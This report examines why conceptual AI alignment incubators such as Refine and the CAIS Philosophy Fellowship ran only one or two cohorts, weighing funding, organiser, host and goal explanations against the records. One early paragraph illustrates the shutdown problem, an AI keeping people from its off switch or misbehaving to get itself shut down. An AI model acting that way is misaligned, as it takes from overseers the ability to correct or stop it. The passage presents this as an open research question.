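# Why conceptual alignment incubators closed after one or two cohorts

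## What conceptual alignment incubators are and which ones closed

Conceptual alignment incubators were short programmes that paid people to develop their own theoretical ideas about how to make advanced AI safe. Very few ran. The clearest example, Refine, took in five people in August 2022, finished that autumn and never ran another cohort. A similar fellowship for academic philosophers ran in 2023 and also stopped after one cohort. Several programmes that place newcomers with established researchers kept going, and some still run today.

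AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people want them to, and keep doing so as they become more capable. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, look for misbehaviour, change the training and look again. Conceptual alignment researchers mainly use argument and mathematics to study what the problem consists of and what a solution could look like. In agent foundations, the most mathematical part of this research, they try to develop a general theory of agents that pursue goals.

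The off switch is a good example of a conceptual problem. An AI system that has been shut down can't achieve its goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep people away from the switch. Making the system value being shut down can create the opposite problem, because it then has a reason to press the switch itself, or to behave badly enough that somebody else does. The question is whether any coherent set of preferences would leave a capable agent useful and still willing to let people decide about the switch. Testing one model can't settle this, because the question is about what any such agent would do. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page lists drafts that include Elliott Thornley's three theorems on the shutdown problem and Simon Goldstein's work on AI that seeks its own shutdown.

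The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building nonprofit, ran that fellowship because it thought the field's basic ideas were unclear. Its *About Us* page describes them as "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and argues that philosophers are the right people to clarify them. This affects training, because a newcomer to experimental work can take over a half-built experiment from a supervisor, whereas a large part of conceptual work is finding a question worth asking, and it's much less clear how to teach that.

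### What counts as an incubator

An incubator is a fixed-length programme in which each participant develops their own research direction instead of joining a mentor's. Each group of participants is called a cohort. Adam Shimi, who ran Refine at the London AI company Conjecture, took the word "incubator" from start-up incubators such as Y Combinator. His *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes how the research version would work.

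Refine's plan was two weeks of reading and debate on the history and philosophy of science and on how anyone could come to know things about alignment, followed by ten weeks of repeated loops. In each loop, a participant would propose an idea and discuss it with the mentor, who would look for its assumptions, its useful parts and its flaws. If the idea was a dead end or mattered less than other things, the participant would write it up and start on another. Otherwise, the next loop would start from the questions the discussion had raised. Shimi hoped each participant would finish with a research bet, an idea promising enough to try for some months without knowing whether it would work. Five established researchers agreed to judge the output of at least some participants at the end.

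The mentor's role is unusual. Shimi wanted generalist mentors who could criticise many kinds of approach without steering participants into their own agenda, though in practice he was the only mentor. He worried that newcomers who learn the field from a specialist also absorb that specialist's view of the problem, and then find it hard to see it any other way.

In an apprenticeship, the participant works on a question that a mentor has already chosen and gets close supervision in return. The best-known example is MATS, called SERI MATS in 2022, which pairs new researchers with established mentors. Conjecture called this the "accelerated PhD model". The model was still in use in 2026, when *Math for AI safety*, a guide for mathematicians entering the field, recommended MATS and a similar programme, SPAR, to people looking for a mentor and a first project. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape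 through the lens of fellowships* (2026), surveyed four programmes using only their public lists of mentor streams and projects. An incubator in the strict sense couldn't publish a list like that, because its participants haven't come up with their projects yet.

A course teaches existing findings and involves little or no new research. Shimi put the introductory programme AGI Safety Fundamentals in this category. A retreat brings people together for days or weeks of intense discussion, usually without a long period of individual research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of agent foundations research, ran a summer retreat with the Center for Applied Rationality. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* describes the 2019 edition as a 16-day "extended retreat" with lessons in rationality, an introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety and several days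 of research on open questions.

Individual grants resemble incubators in that the researcher picks the question. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists a $30,000 grant to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel for independent work on self-reference, using tools from several branches of abstract mathematics. Unlike an incubator, a grant doesn't provide a cohort or a mentor. Conjecture named this lack as one of the field's main obstacles, because feedback comes mostly from other researchers and a beginner usually doesn't know any. Three years after his grant, Gietelink Oldenziel joined Refine's first cohort.

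These categories overlap. AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018, puts newcomers into teams that work on a project under a research lead. Shimi, who had been involved in its most recent edition, thought that it had become a version of the accelerated PhD, while earlier editions had lacked detailed feedback from generalist mentors. PIBBSS, a summer fellowship now called Principles of Intelligence, brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. Like an incubator, it aims for variety, but Shimi noted that it did not directly aim to produce new conceptual researchers, or even necessarily new approaches. He was launching a programme and had a reason to find a gap for it to fill, so his judgments of other programmes deserve some caution. His distinction is still useful for classifying programmes by who chooses the research question and whether the participant then gets months of support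 to pursue it.

All of these programmes need outside money, most of which came from a few funders. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to reduce risks from AI and other catastrophes. It paid for Refine's cohort and gave AI Safety Camp $41,000 in 2019. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in this period. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was another regular source. For part of 2022, the FTX Future Fund also gave out money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until the exchange went bankrupt that November.

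### What counts as closing

A programme has closed if it finished at least one cohort, its organisers had suggested there might be another, and none followed. An announcement from the organisers is enough to establish this. Without one, two years with no new cohort and no definite plan for one is a reasonable threshold. The exact number is arbitrary, but fellowships of this kind tend to run yearly, so a programme that has been silent for two years has missed at least one round.

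The definition requires the prospect of another cohort in order to exclude one-offs. A research programme planned for a single summer ends as intended, so there is no closure to explain. A pause differs from a closure because the organisers skip a round but say when, or on what condition, they will return. In an absorption, another programme takes over the participants, staff or method and continues the work. A change of name is none of these. SERI MATS became MATS and PIBBSS became Principles of Intelligence, and neither closed.

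Organisers of a first cohort rarely promise a second without conditions, and they hardly ever publish a notice when a fellowship closes. People therefore often infer that a programme has closed because it has announced nothing further, so it matters which cases have better evidence.

### The cases

Public records document the start and end of three programmes that stopped after one or two cohorts. Only Refine fully meets both definitions. Others may have closed without leaving much of a record, so three is a minimum.

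| Programme | Ran | Participants | Evidence that it closed | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | August to October 2022 | 5 | Founder's statement, November 2022 | Full |
| CAIS Philosophy Fellowship | January to August 2023 | About 12 | No later cohort | Partial |
| AI Safety Research Program | October 2019 to March 2020 | 20 | No later edition | Weak |

Refine's five participants were Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already had deep contact with alignment research, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They started in France for administrative reasons, with a move to Conjecture's London offices planned for later. Conjecture handled operations.

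The evidence for the closure is a retrospective that Shimi published on 24 November 2022, a few weeks after the cohort ended. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he wrote that he was "not planning any new cohort in the foreseeable future". That could mean a pause, but he gave no date or condition for a return, and four years have now passed. The Alignment Forum's entry, *Refine*, which Ruby and Bagiński last updated in November 2025, describes the programme in the past tense.

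The evidence suggests that Refine was not meant to run only once. Everyone involved spoke of a "first cohort", and before it began Conjecture said that if the programme produced exciting research and researchers, finding ways to repeat and scale it would become a company priority. By Shimi's own account the cohort missed its main target, so that condition arguably wasn't met. That would be a reason for closing the programme, but it doesn't show that the organisers had planned it as a one-off.

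It is harder to decide whether a programme has closed when another may have absorbed parts of it. One reason Shimi gave for stopping Refine was that SERI MATS was already doing well at producing conceptual researchers and seemed open to taking in some of Refine's ideas. MATS may well have adopted some of them, but it still pairs participants with mentors, so it doesn't seem to have adopted the rule that made Refine an incubator, which was that participants choose their own direction. A programme counts as closed here if that rule is lost, even if another programme uses its reading list.

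The CAIS Philosophy Fellowship was larger. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered each fellow a $60,000 grant, plus student fees and a housing stipend, for work from January to August 2023. A dozen academic philosophers came for seven months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023). Open Philanthropy funded the fellowship through a $1,433,000 grant that also covered a workshop and some competition prizes (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, 2023). Twelve fellows' grants of $60,000 would have come to $720,000, about half of the total.

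The CAIS philosophy fellowship resembled an incubator in most respects. It was a full-time, fixed-length programme in which a cohort of fellows wrote original papers on conceptual questions. It is less clear how freely they chose those questions. When a reader of *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* asked about continuing existing research, an organiser answered that fellows could do so within the fellowship if it matched work CAIS was excited to see, and otherwise in their free time. Fellows had more freedom than they would on a mentor's project, but less than at Refine, whose purpose was to leave the research direction open.

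The fellows also differed from Refine's participants. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* describes the fellows as PhD students, postdocs and professors of philosophy. Most of them would have had a discipline to return to, with its own journals and jobs, whereas Refine's participants were trying to become independent alignment researchers, a much less secure position. One of the fellowship's stated aims was to encourage AI safety research inside academic philosophy, and a single cohort could make some progress on that before disbanding.

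Another reader asked whether the fellowship would recur. The organiser replied that this depended on several things, including the results of the first round, and that if all went well the team would be "excited to run this again next year". CAIS also invited people to sign up for news of future programmes. The fellowship belongs on the list as a partial case, because CAIS had neither declared it a one-off nor committed to a second round, and appears to have given no public reason for the absence of one.

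The AI Safety Research Program is older and less well known. According to its *AISRP 2019*, 44 people applied with their own research proposals, and the organisers accepted 20. The participants spent two weeks commenting on each other's ideas, then met for five days at a farm near Oxford, where ten senior researchers gave talks and criticism. There they formed six teams, each with its own project. The teams spent two weeks finalising their proposals and ten weeks working remotely, then held an eight-day retreat near Prague and took three more weeks to finish their drafts.

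This was an incubator if the test is who chooses the question, and it ran three years before anyone at Conjecture used the word. However, it covered AI safety in general, not just conceptual work, and there is little evidence that it closed. The organisers offered a mailing list for "similar events in the future", which did not commit them to holding any, and they seem to have announced neither a second edition nor a decision not to hold one. It may have been a one-off. It can show that the format existed before Refine, but it is weak evidence about why such programmes end.

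This list excludes two similar programmes, the MIRI summer programme and AFFINE. The MIRI programme was a retreat, and it had reached its fifth edition by 2019, so it did not close after one or two cohorts. AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory, has so far held one edition, in 2026, with thirty participants. Its organisers, who call it a retreat in their retrospective, *AFFINE*, share much of Refine's outlook. They wanted people to look for new ways of framing the problem, and had them teach one another so as not to depend on a few mentors. But they told participants not to work on anything that could make significant headway within a month, which rules out the long research phase of an incubator. AFFINE also has not closed, and its organisers were planning another seminar for as early as the end of 2026, along with a fellowship for longer-term thinking.

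## What each explanation predicts and what the records can show

People give five main explanations for why these programmes stopped: FTX's money disappeared, the host organisation changed direction, the organisers were exhausted or had something better to do, funders preferred results that are easy to judge, and there were too few mentors. A sixth, simpler possibility is that the programmes missed their own goals, so the people running them saw no reason to repeat them.

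Some of these are events that can end a programme on a particular date, such as a refused grant or a resignation, while others are conditions that leave it fragile for as long as it runs. PIBBSS, for example, survived the departure of its founding director, Nora Ammann, who had led it since 2021 and left for a job at ARIA, a British government research funder. PIBBSS's *New Executive Team and Board* names two successors: Dušan Nešić, who had run operations for about two years, and Lucas Teixeira, who had joined about eight months earlier and managed research. The same resignation would probably have closed a programme with a single organiser. The founder's departure would then be a true explanation for the closure, but the lack of a successor would matter at least as much.

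A fellowship can also close without anyone deciding to close it. Because it runs in cohorts, it stops unless somebody finds the money, staff and mentors for the next one, whereas an organisation with permanent staff has to decide to shut down. Even complete records might therefore not include a decision to close the fellowship.

### What should be visible

The table gives the evidence to look for. Most of it concerns the order of events or the fate of similar programmes.

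| Explanation | What should be visible if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost funding | A funder refuses, cuts or withdraws a grant before the organisers decide to stop | The organisers never sought money for another cohort, or decided before the money disappeared |
| Host changed direction | The host moves staff or money to other work before the decision, and cuts its other training work too | The host offers to continue, or another host is available |
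| Organisers exhausted or drawn elsewhere | The organiser leaves or takes on other work, and nobody takes over although money and a host are available | A capable successor is ready and the programme closes anyway |
| Funders prefer legible output | Conceptual programmes lose grants while experimental ones of similar quality keep theirs | Funders cut both alike, or go on paying for conceptual programmes |
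| Too few mentors | Organisers turn away good applicants, or shrink or postpone a cohort, for want of mentors | Suitable mentors offer their time and the programme closes anyway |
| Missed its own goal | Organisers set a target in advance, judge that the cohort fell short and give that as a reason | Organisers think the cohort met its target |

Lost funding is in principle the easiest explanation to test, because the loss has to come before the decision to close. Shimi announced in November 2022 that he planned no new Refine cohort, so a grant refused in January 2023 couldn't explain his decision.

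A refusal that came early enough would still be ambiguous. The LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022, and a fund with a higher bar can reject a programme it would have liked to support. A funder with plenty of money can also turn down conceptual work because it can't tell whether the work is any good. The applicant gets the same email in both cases, so one has to look at what else the funder paid for that year to tell them apart.

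If the host explanation is right and Conjecture had lost interest in training researchers, its other training work should have shrunk too. Yet Open Philanthropy recommended $457,380 to Conjecture for a collaboration with MATS, and Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)* lists another $224,000 to the company in May 2023 for an "AI Safety Technical Program". These grants are some evidence that Conjecture didn't withdraw from training completely. It may still have lost interest in running an incubator, which takes more commitment than helping with somebody else's programme.

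Missing a goal is hard to isolate as a cause because it contributes to most of the other causes. A disappointing cohort makes the funder more doubtful, the host less patient and the organiser keener to do something else. So even when an organiser moved on, poor results may have been the reason.

### How programmes can close without a common cause

Suppose that a programme needs three things before it can run another cohort. The numbers here are invented. Each year, its funder renews the money with probability 0.8, its organiser stays with probability 0.7, and its host still wants it with probability 0.8. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

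0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448, or about 0.45.

The chance of two renewals in a row is 0.448 × 0.448, or about 0.20. So about four in five such programmes would close after one or two cohorts, even though each of the three conditions is more likely than not to hold in any given year.

No single cause would dominate. Among programmes that failed to renew, about 20% would have lost only their money, 35% only their organiser and 20% only their host. The remaining 25% would have lost two or all three. Founders would give different explanations in interviews, and all of them could be accurate. Fixing one problem would help less than those explanations suggest. With guaranteed money, 69% of programmes would still close after one or two cohorts.

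The result depends on the risks being fairly large. If each of the three held with probability 0.95, nearly three in four programmes would reach a third cohort, and a run of early closures would need a special explanation. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, so the example shows only that programmes can close often without a common cause.

The risks may also be correlated. If the three probabilities stay the same, but money and host always fail together and only in years when the organiser also leaves, the chance of another cohort rises from 0.45 to 0.7 because the failures fall in the same years. The chance of two renewals in a row rises to 0.49. Closures would be less common but harder to explain, since two thirds of them would involve losing the money, host and organiser at once.

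Refine's host, Conjecture, listed FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and six other named backers as investors when it introduced itself in April 2022. One bankruptcy could in principle reduce both the grants available to a programme and the resources of the company running it. It can also affect several programmes in the same year, and their closures would then be weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases.

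Renewals are also correlated from year to year, because some programmes are more likely to renew than others. Suppose half of them renew with probability 0.8 each year and the other half with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.45, but the chance of two renewals in a row is about 0.33, instead of the 0.20 it would be if every programme had the average probability. Almost nine in ten of the programmes that reach a second cohort are from the first group. A programme that has lasted for years therefore probably had some advantage besides luck, so the survivors are worth studying closely.

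### Two programmes that continued

PIBBSS and MATS are the natural programs to compare with Refine. Both received their first recorded grants in late 2021, less than a year before Refine's cohort began, and both were still running in 2026.

Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *December 2021* that PIBBSS began with $305,000 from the LTFF. The evaluator, Evan Hubinger, supported the grant mainly because strong mentors wanted to take part. He worried that people from other disciplines might not stay in AI safety afterwards, but thought finding out was worth the money. The fund added $180,200 in June 2022 for more fellows and a residency.

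The first PIBBSS cohort had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. The organisers estimated in their review that six to ten fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, but complained that too little of it had become output others could read. They also said mentorship was scarce in the field. Even so, they judged the fellowship "worth running again" and applied for funding to do so.

In March 2023 the LTFF gave PIBBSS $100,000 for six additional fellows, and Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for the fellowship. That summer's cohort had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, according to PIBBSS's *Retrospective* (2024), and two people organised it, together doing the work of about one and a half full-time jobs. A handful of fellows pursued their own research without a mentor, so PIBBSS was running something close to a small incubator inside a mentored programme. The organisers set a high bar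 for working without a mentor and thought the arrangement worked well.

PIBBSS was short of money in 2024. It cut its closing retreat for lack of budget, and its organisers said they would officially open the 2025 round only once they had confirmed the funding. They thanked four funders by name, including the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but not Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy funded PIBBSS again in May 2025, with three grants totalling $1,686,290, which Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* describes as following its March 2023 support. The London cohort of summer 2026 was the fifth, counting the 2025 round. PIBBSS (2026) also announced a first winter cohort of about 20 people, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

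MATS started with less recorded money and grew much faster. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* lists initial grants of $195,000, which Open Philanthropy recommended in November 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* lists a total of $1,008,127 for the second cohort. The LTFF contributed $316,000 in June 2022 and retroactively paid one organiser $27,000 for managing the first two rounds.

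In November 2022, the month FTX went bankrupt, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.05 million for the third cohort. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* lists a further $1.54 million for that cohort through a second sponsor. The decision may have predated the bankruptcy, but Open Philanthropy kept funding the program afterward. The fourth cohort received $428,942 from Open Philanthropy through the first sponsor, and Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* lists another $1.24 million from the same funder in June 2023. Together, these two grants were less than half of the third cohort's total. Open Philanthropy then recommended $2.64 million in November 2023, and its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists $3.38 million for the next two rounds. These grants come to about $12.5 million in under three years, not counting a separate $2.3 million for research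 expenses in the winter of 2024–25.

By 2026 MATS was running three cohorts a year. About 2,200 people applied for the tenth, held that summer, according to MATS (2026). *Autumn 2026* lists the eleventh as running from 28 September to 4 December, and the next is due to start on 19 January 2027. When applications for the eleventh opened, MATS (2026) reported 527 alumni and more than 100 mentors.

PIBBSS is the more informative comparison for Refine. Its recorded grants before 2025 total about $824,000, a small fraction of what MATS received, though that figure leaves out the amounts from some funders. It also had versions of most of the problems in the table. Its first cohort produced too little readable output, mentors were scarce, a later budget fell short and its founder left. PIBBSS survived all of these problems, so none of them is enough on its own to close every programme, but they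 could still have closed one with fewer people or no other funder.

A weakness of this comparison is that neither PIBBSS nor MATS is an incubator, and both were included because they survived. If the incubator format itself makes programmes hard to sustain, finding out why would require an incubator that lasted, rather than two mentored programmes.

### Gaps in the evidence

Retrospectives usually come from the people who decided to close the program. Shimi wrote his while working for Conjecture, Refine's host, and would have had good reasons to be polite about both Conjecture and the LTFF. His admission that Refine missed its main target is more credible than a complaint about someone else's work, because it reflects on his own. But it can't show how much the shortfall influenced the decision to close.

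The intended audience can also affect what a retrospective includes. PIBBSS based its public account of the 2023 cohort on a much longer internal report. Its account of 2024 ended by asking for support and offering funders the full version. This isn't improper, but doubts about staff or relations with a host are more likely to appear in the full versions than in the public ones.

Without figures on how many conceptual researchers MATS and similar programmes produced, it's hard to say whether Refine did badly or had set itself a harder target. A reader asked for these figures in the comments under Conjecture's retrospective. Shimi knew of none, though he guessed that the MATS organisers might have some.

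Grant databases have a different bias, because they list only successful applications. The LTFF's report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an acceptance rate of 37.4%, or 50.0% excluding applications that the fund rejected at first glance. With 327 grants paid out, the lower rate implies more than 500 refusals, and the fund named none of them. This is a serious problem for the lost-funding explanation, because the best evidence for it would be a refusal.

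Successful grants can also be missing from the public list. In the same period, 52 grantees, about one in six, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. They received $1.41 million in total. Many others appear only as "Anonymous". The LTFF paid for Refine's cohort, yet no entry in the list names Refine. The grant may have gone to one of the 52 or be listed under "Anonymous". Because the list can omit a grant that the fund made, the lack of an entry for a second cohort is poor evidence that nobody sought funding for one.

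The LTFF kept funding research by people who had been through Refine. Bergal and colleagues record $50,182 for Paul Bricman in November 2022 and $30,000 for Tamsin Leake in February 2023. So the fund was still willing to support some of the cohort, although funding two researchers costs much less than funding another programme.

Searching by programme name misses some grants because funders listed them under a sponsor or an organiser. The LTFF listed PIBBSS's first grant under EA Switzerland and two later ones under Ammann's name. It listed its $316,000 for MATS under an organiser, Victor Warlop, while Open Philanthropy sent its money for MATS through two sponsors. Approved grants that applicants didn't take are even harder to trace. The LTFF's December 2021 report mentions three, worth $102,000, that the applicants later withdrew, but gives no names. If an organiser turned down money for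 a second cohort, that would be strong evidence that funding wasn't the obstacle, but it could easily appear in the records only as an unnamed withdrawal.

Nor is it on public record whether CAIS ever asked for money to run a second Philosophy Fellowship.

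## Refine: its aim, its results and its founder's reasons for stopping

Adam Shimi wanted Refine to produce independent researchers with agendas radically different from existing ones. He named as models five well-known alignment researchers with their own approaches to the problem: John Wentworth, Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and Steve Byrnes. This was an ambitious target for a three-month programme, especially one open to newcomers.

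He wanted so much variety because none of the existing approaches looked to him like a complete solution, and because he thought difficult scientific discoveries had often come from many partial views of a problem, not from one genius. In Conjecture's account of the programme, he called such partial views "productive mistakes", meaning ideas that fall short of a solution but give later researchers something to build on. He thought the field was making too few of them.

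### The plan

Shimi announced Refine in April 2022 as a full-time fellowship for four or five people. The programme would pay each fellow about $3,000 a month after tax and cover travel and housing. Shimi expected further cohorts and encouraged people who missed the first round to apply anyway.

Under the April plan, each participant would finish with one research bet that looked worth another six months of work and promising enough for a funder to support. Shimi would help them write the grant applications. This goal was much more modest than producing a radically new agenda, and Refine looks considerably better judged by it.

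When choosing participants, Shimi gave most weight to being "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for good start-up founders, who keep trying new things when the obvious ones fail. He gave less weight to access to strange ideas and unusual ways of framing a problem, and least to understanding of alignment, because he assumed that anyone who bothered to apply would have the minimum. He thought it was a mistake to expect a conceptual researcher to know the whole literature, have mastered mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Familiarity with the field could even do harm if it made newcomers dismiss their own odd ideas too early.

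Before Refine started, the group read posts by Wentworth, Hubinger, Christiano, Andrew Critch and Nate Soares, which present different views of the alignment problem. Shimi had planned a month of study, but by July he had cut it to two weeks. The first week was about how sciences make progress. The second was a survey of conceptual alignment research, along with a framing of the problem that Shimi called "unbounded atomic optimization".

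Participants spent the other ten weeks cycling through ideas, feedback and writing. Shimi organised blog post days, on which participants published what they had, and held the first after only a week of reading. He intended to judge participants at selection and after the programme, but not in between, because he thought the anxiety of constant evaluation was harmful. That was considerate, but it may have made it harder to notice halfway through that nobody was heading towards a radically new agenda.

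### What the cohort produced

Shimi reported in his November retrospective that two of the five participants were pursuing their own research bets, though these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still building a bet, and a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (recruiting, training and supporting researchers). The fifth felt they needed more skills before working directly on alignment. Shimi didn't say which participant was which. Refine aimed to create researchers with radically different agendas, and by that measure he scored the cohort 0 out of 5 and wrote that the pilot had failed.

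Shimi was much happier with other results. Participants had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which he found exciting. They had also become more productive and met many people in the field. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. He expected most, if not all, of them to make relevant contributions.

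The survey is decent evidence that participants valued their time at Refine. It's weaker evidence that the programme deserved a second round, because there were only five respondents, and they were answering questions for the programme that had selected, paid and taught them. They could also have enjoyed Refine and learned a lot without coming any closer to a research agenda of their own.

Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end. He added in a footnote that some participants already worked in alignment when they arrived, and that he had also received negative feedback. He gave the positive comments more weight because he considered the field negative by default.

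The posts are a mixture of proposals and notes by people still learning the subject. Ruby and Bagiński list one by Paul Bricman on testing alignment proposals against a range of risk scenarios, and another on tying an AI system's internal representations to human ones. Chin Ze Shen asked what would happen if researchers treated AI safety like ordinary engineering safety, and also wrote a newcomer's guide to the field, some thoughts on an introductory course, and a post called "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time". Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel contributed "All the posts I will never write". That is reasonable output for three months, but it fits Shimi's judgement that nobody had yet found a radically new approach.

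### The reasons Shimi gave

Shimi gave three reasons for not planning another cohort. First, aiming Refine fully at its target would require more effort. Second, SERI MATS was succeeding at training conceptual researchers. Third, he considered his own team's work at Conjecture, on how researchers could make progress on alignment at all, "far more fundamental and neglected than field-building".

Of Shimi's three reasons for stopping, only the first involves Refine's failure, because a second cohort that hit the target would take more work than the first had. The other two are about what he could do instead, and they might have persuaded him even if the first cohort had gone somewhat better.

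Later in the same retrospective, he also questioned Refine's goal of creating new researchers. In July he had argued that the field needed far more people attacking alignment from many angles, but by November he had become suspicious of such indirect goals. Somebody still has to work out what would solve alignment, and he thought a programme like Refine left that question to the next generation.

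He accepted that this could make sense in some circumstances. If dangerous AI were far off, the benefits of training researchers would have time to compound. Even if it were close, someone with no ideas of their own might do best by helping others find some. But Shimi believed he had a promising plan of his own, and thought he was worse at field-building than nearly all the field-builders he knew.

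This argument is a better reason for Shimi not to run Refine than for nobody to run it. Someone with no competing research plan, or with more talent for organising, could accept every step and still think a second cohort worthwhile. The argument is also somewhat at odds with what he had written in July. If none of the existing approaches is likely to be a full solution, a researcher's confidence in one more approach is a weak reason to stop looking for others. The argument is stronger if time is so short that a newcomer's ideas would arrive too late, but Shimi had already accounted for short timelines when he designed the programme.

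### How much 0 out of 5 can show

Five people are too few to measure the success rate of a programme that aims at something rare. Suppose each participant had a one-in-ten chance of developing a radically new agenda, independently of the others. The chance that all five would fall short is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

If each participant had a one-in-five chance of success, the probability of a zero score would still be about 0.33. Each participant's chance would have to be about 45% for that probability to fall to one in twenty. The score is therefore good evidence that Refine was not spectacularly effective, but little evidence about whether it had a modest success rate or none at all. A one-in-ten chance would have been impressive for this target, because a programme with five places would then produce a new agenda every second cohort on average.

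Shimi's judgement that the cohort was not on course deserves more weight than the score alone would give it, because he had mentored the participants for three months. He thought that each of them still needed to improve in at least one trait that independent research requires.

The timing is harder to defend. Three months is short for learning a difficult subject and then developing a new approach to it, and a few more weeks make little difference. When people discussed reviving Refine in 2024, one thought that getting started on a new conceptual direction took about ten times as long. Another, who had talked to Shimi about the programme, agreed that it had been too short and considered his verdict a bit harsh. This person expected very few genuinely new directions even if the organisers did everything right, and thought that the most common successes would be variations on existing approaches.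 By that standard, two of the five had already succeeded.

Judged by the April goal, Refine's result was similar. Two participants had research bets and a third was still working on one. The LTFF's grants to Bricman and Tamsin Leake are also encouraging, though it isn't clear that they were the two participants Shimi had counted as having bets. Two or possibly three out of five would be a respectable result for a first attempt.

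Another way to judge Refine would have been to ask whether established researchers thought the participants were on their way to something new. Refine had arranged for nearly this, with Byrnes, Kosoy, Hubinger, Wentworth and Ramana Kumar as its five outside judges. But in the retrospective, Shimi described outside feedback only in general terms and gave no individual verdicts. The published score is therefore his alone, and it's hard to tell whether the five judges would have been more favorable.

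All five participants continued to work on AI safety in some form. In 2023 Leake founded Orthogonal, a European non-profit for agent foundations. Its main agenda, QACI, sought a formal solution to alignment that would still work for superintelligent systems. This comes closest to what Shimi had wanted, though Leake largely shared MIRI's view of the risks. One donor at first dismissed Orthogonal as too similar to MIRI, then found its ideas distinct enough to give it $15,000. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed a way to test AI models for dangerous knowledge without publishing the correct answers in readable form. Chin Ze Shen moved into governance and was a founding member of the AI Standards Lab, which helps turn research into text for technical standards (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Chin Ze Shen*). Linsefors, who had initiated the first AI Safety Camp, was still helping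 to run the programme in 2024, and it accepted completion of Refine as research experience for prospective project leads. Since 2024, Gietelink Oldenziel has helped announce a series of conferences on theoretical alignment and, later, new training programmes. One of these, described in Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), is a three-month fellowship of mentored research, which is closer to the apprenticeship model than Refine was.

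On a generous reading, Leake's work would raise the score to 1 out of 5. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to Refine, since four of the five participants had already worked on alignment or thought about it a lot before they arrived. Shimi's prediction that most of them would contribute to the field has held up well. The score of 0 out of 5 was a fair report of whether the pilot had reached his original target by November 2022, but a poor basis for estimating what the format could achieve over several cohorts.

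### Whether a second cohort could have fixed the faults

Shimi blamed the result on a "lack of optimization". He thought he could have aimed much harder at the target at several points, and he named faults in recruitment, selection and the programme's structure.

Refine's founder had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities in which many people already worried about AI. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he thought there had been no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He could have tried to attract a wider range of applicants for a second cohort by contacting university departments and professional societies directly. That might not have been enough, because PIBBSS had recruited a more varied group and still had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

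When a reader asked whether somebody should start a "Refine 2.0", Shimi replied that the main thing he didn't expect MATS to cover was outreach to very different kinds of people, though he thought PIBBSS had a fair chance of managing it. Refine's first cohort had mostly failed to deliver this outreach, which he considered the hardest part of the program to replace, so a second cohort would have had to build it almost from scratch.

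The selection process would have been harder to fix. Shimi concluded that he should have selected much more strongly for people who wanted to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible, could tolerate the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generated their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. An application can show some of these traits, and Refine's application already included a work task. But it is difficult to assess whether someone can tolerate months of insecure and possibly fruitless work before they have tried it.

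Better selection might also have made it harder to recruit more broadly. A sociologist who has just heard of the alignment problem is unlikely to want to start work on it immediately. People who do want to are more likely to come from the communities where Shimi had already advertised. A second cohort could have compromised by looking for a few unusual, highly motivated people, but stricter selection would have required many more applicants.

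Changing the structure would have been easier. The group had spent most of its time getting feedback on ideas and discussing two topics from the opening weeks, unbounded atomic optimization and "epistemological vigilance". Shimi now thought that participants needed more explicit exercises, such as mapping out how a piece of research could lead to a solution. He also wanted them to begin by looking for flaws in models of alignment and surveying the state of the art broadly. They all understood the problem deeply by the end, but if they had understood it that well from the start, they would have needed less help making their ideas relevant to alignment.

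A thorough tour of existing approaches could narrow newcomers' view of the problem, just as Shimi feared a specialist mentor would. The risk is perhaps smaller when people meet many views at once instead of one mentor's. Even so, the new curriculum might have produced better-informed researchers with less unusual ideas, which would have improved the quality of the work but not the score.

These problems didn't make a second cohort pointless, because the advertising and curriculum could both have been improved. Organisers usually discover such problems in a programme's first run. Shimi didn't list the programme's length as a fault, although it may have been the most serious one. A longer programme would have cost much more and taken up far more of his time. At $3,000 a month, stipends for five people come to $45,000 for three months and $180,000 for a year, before housing and travel.

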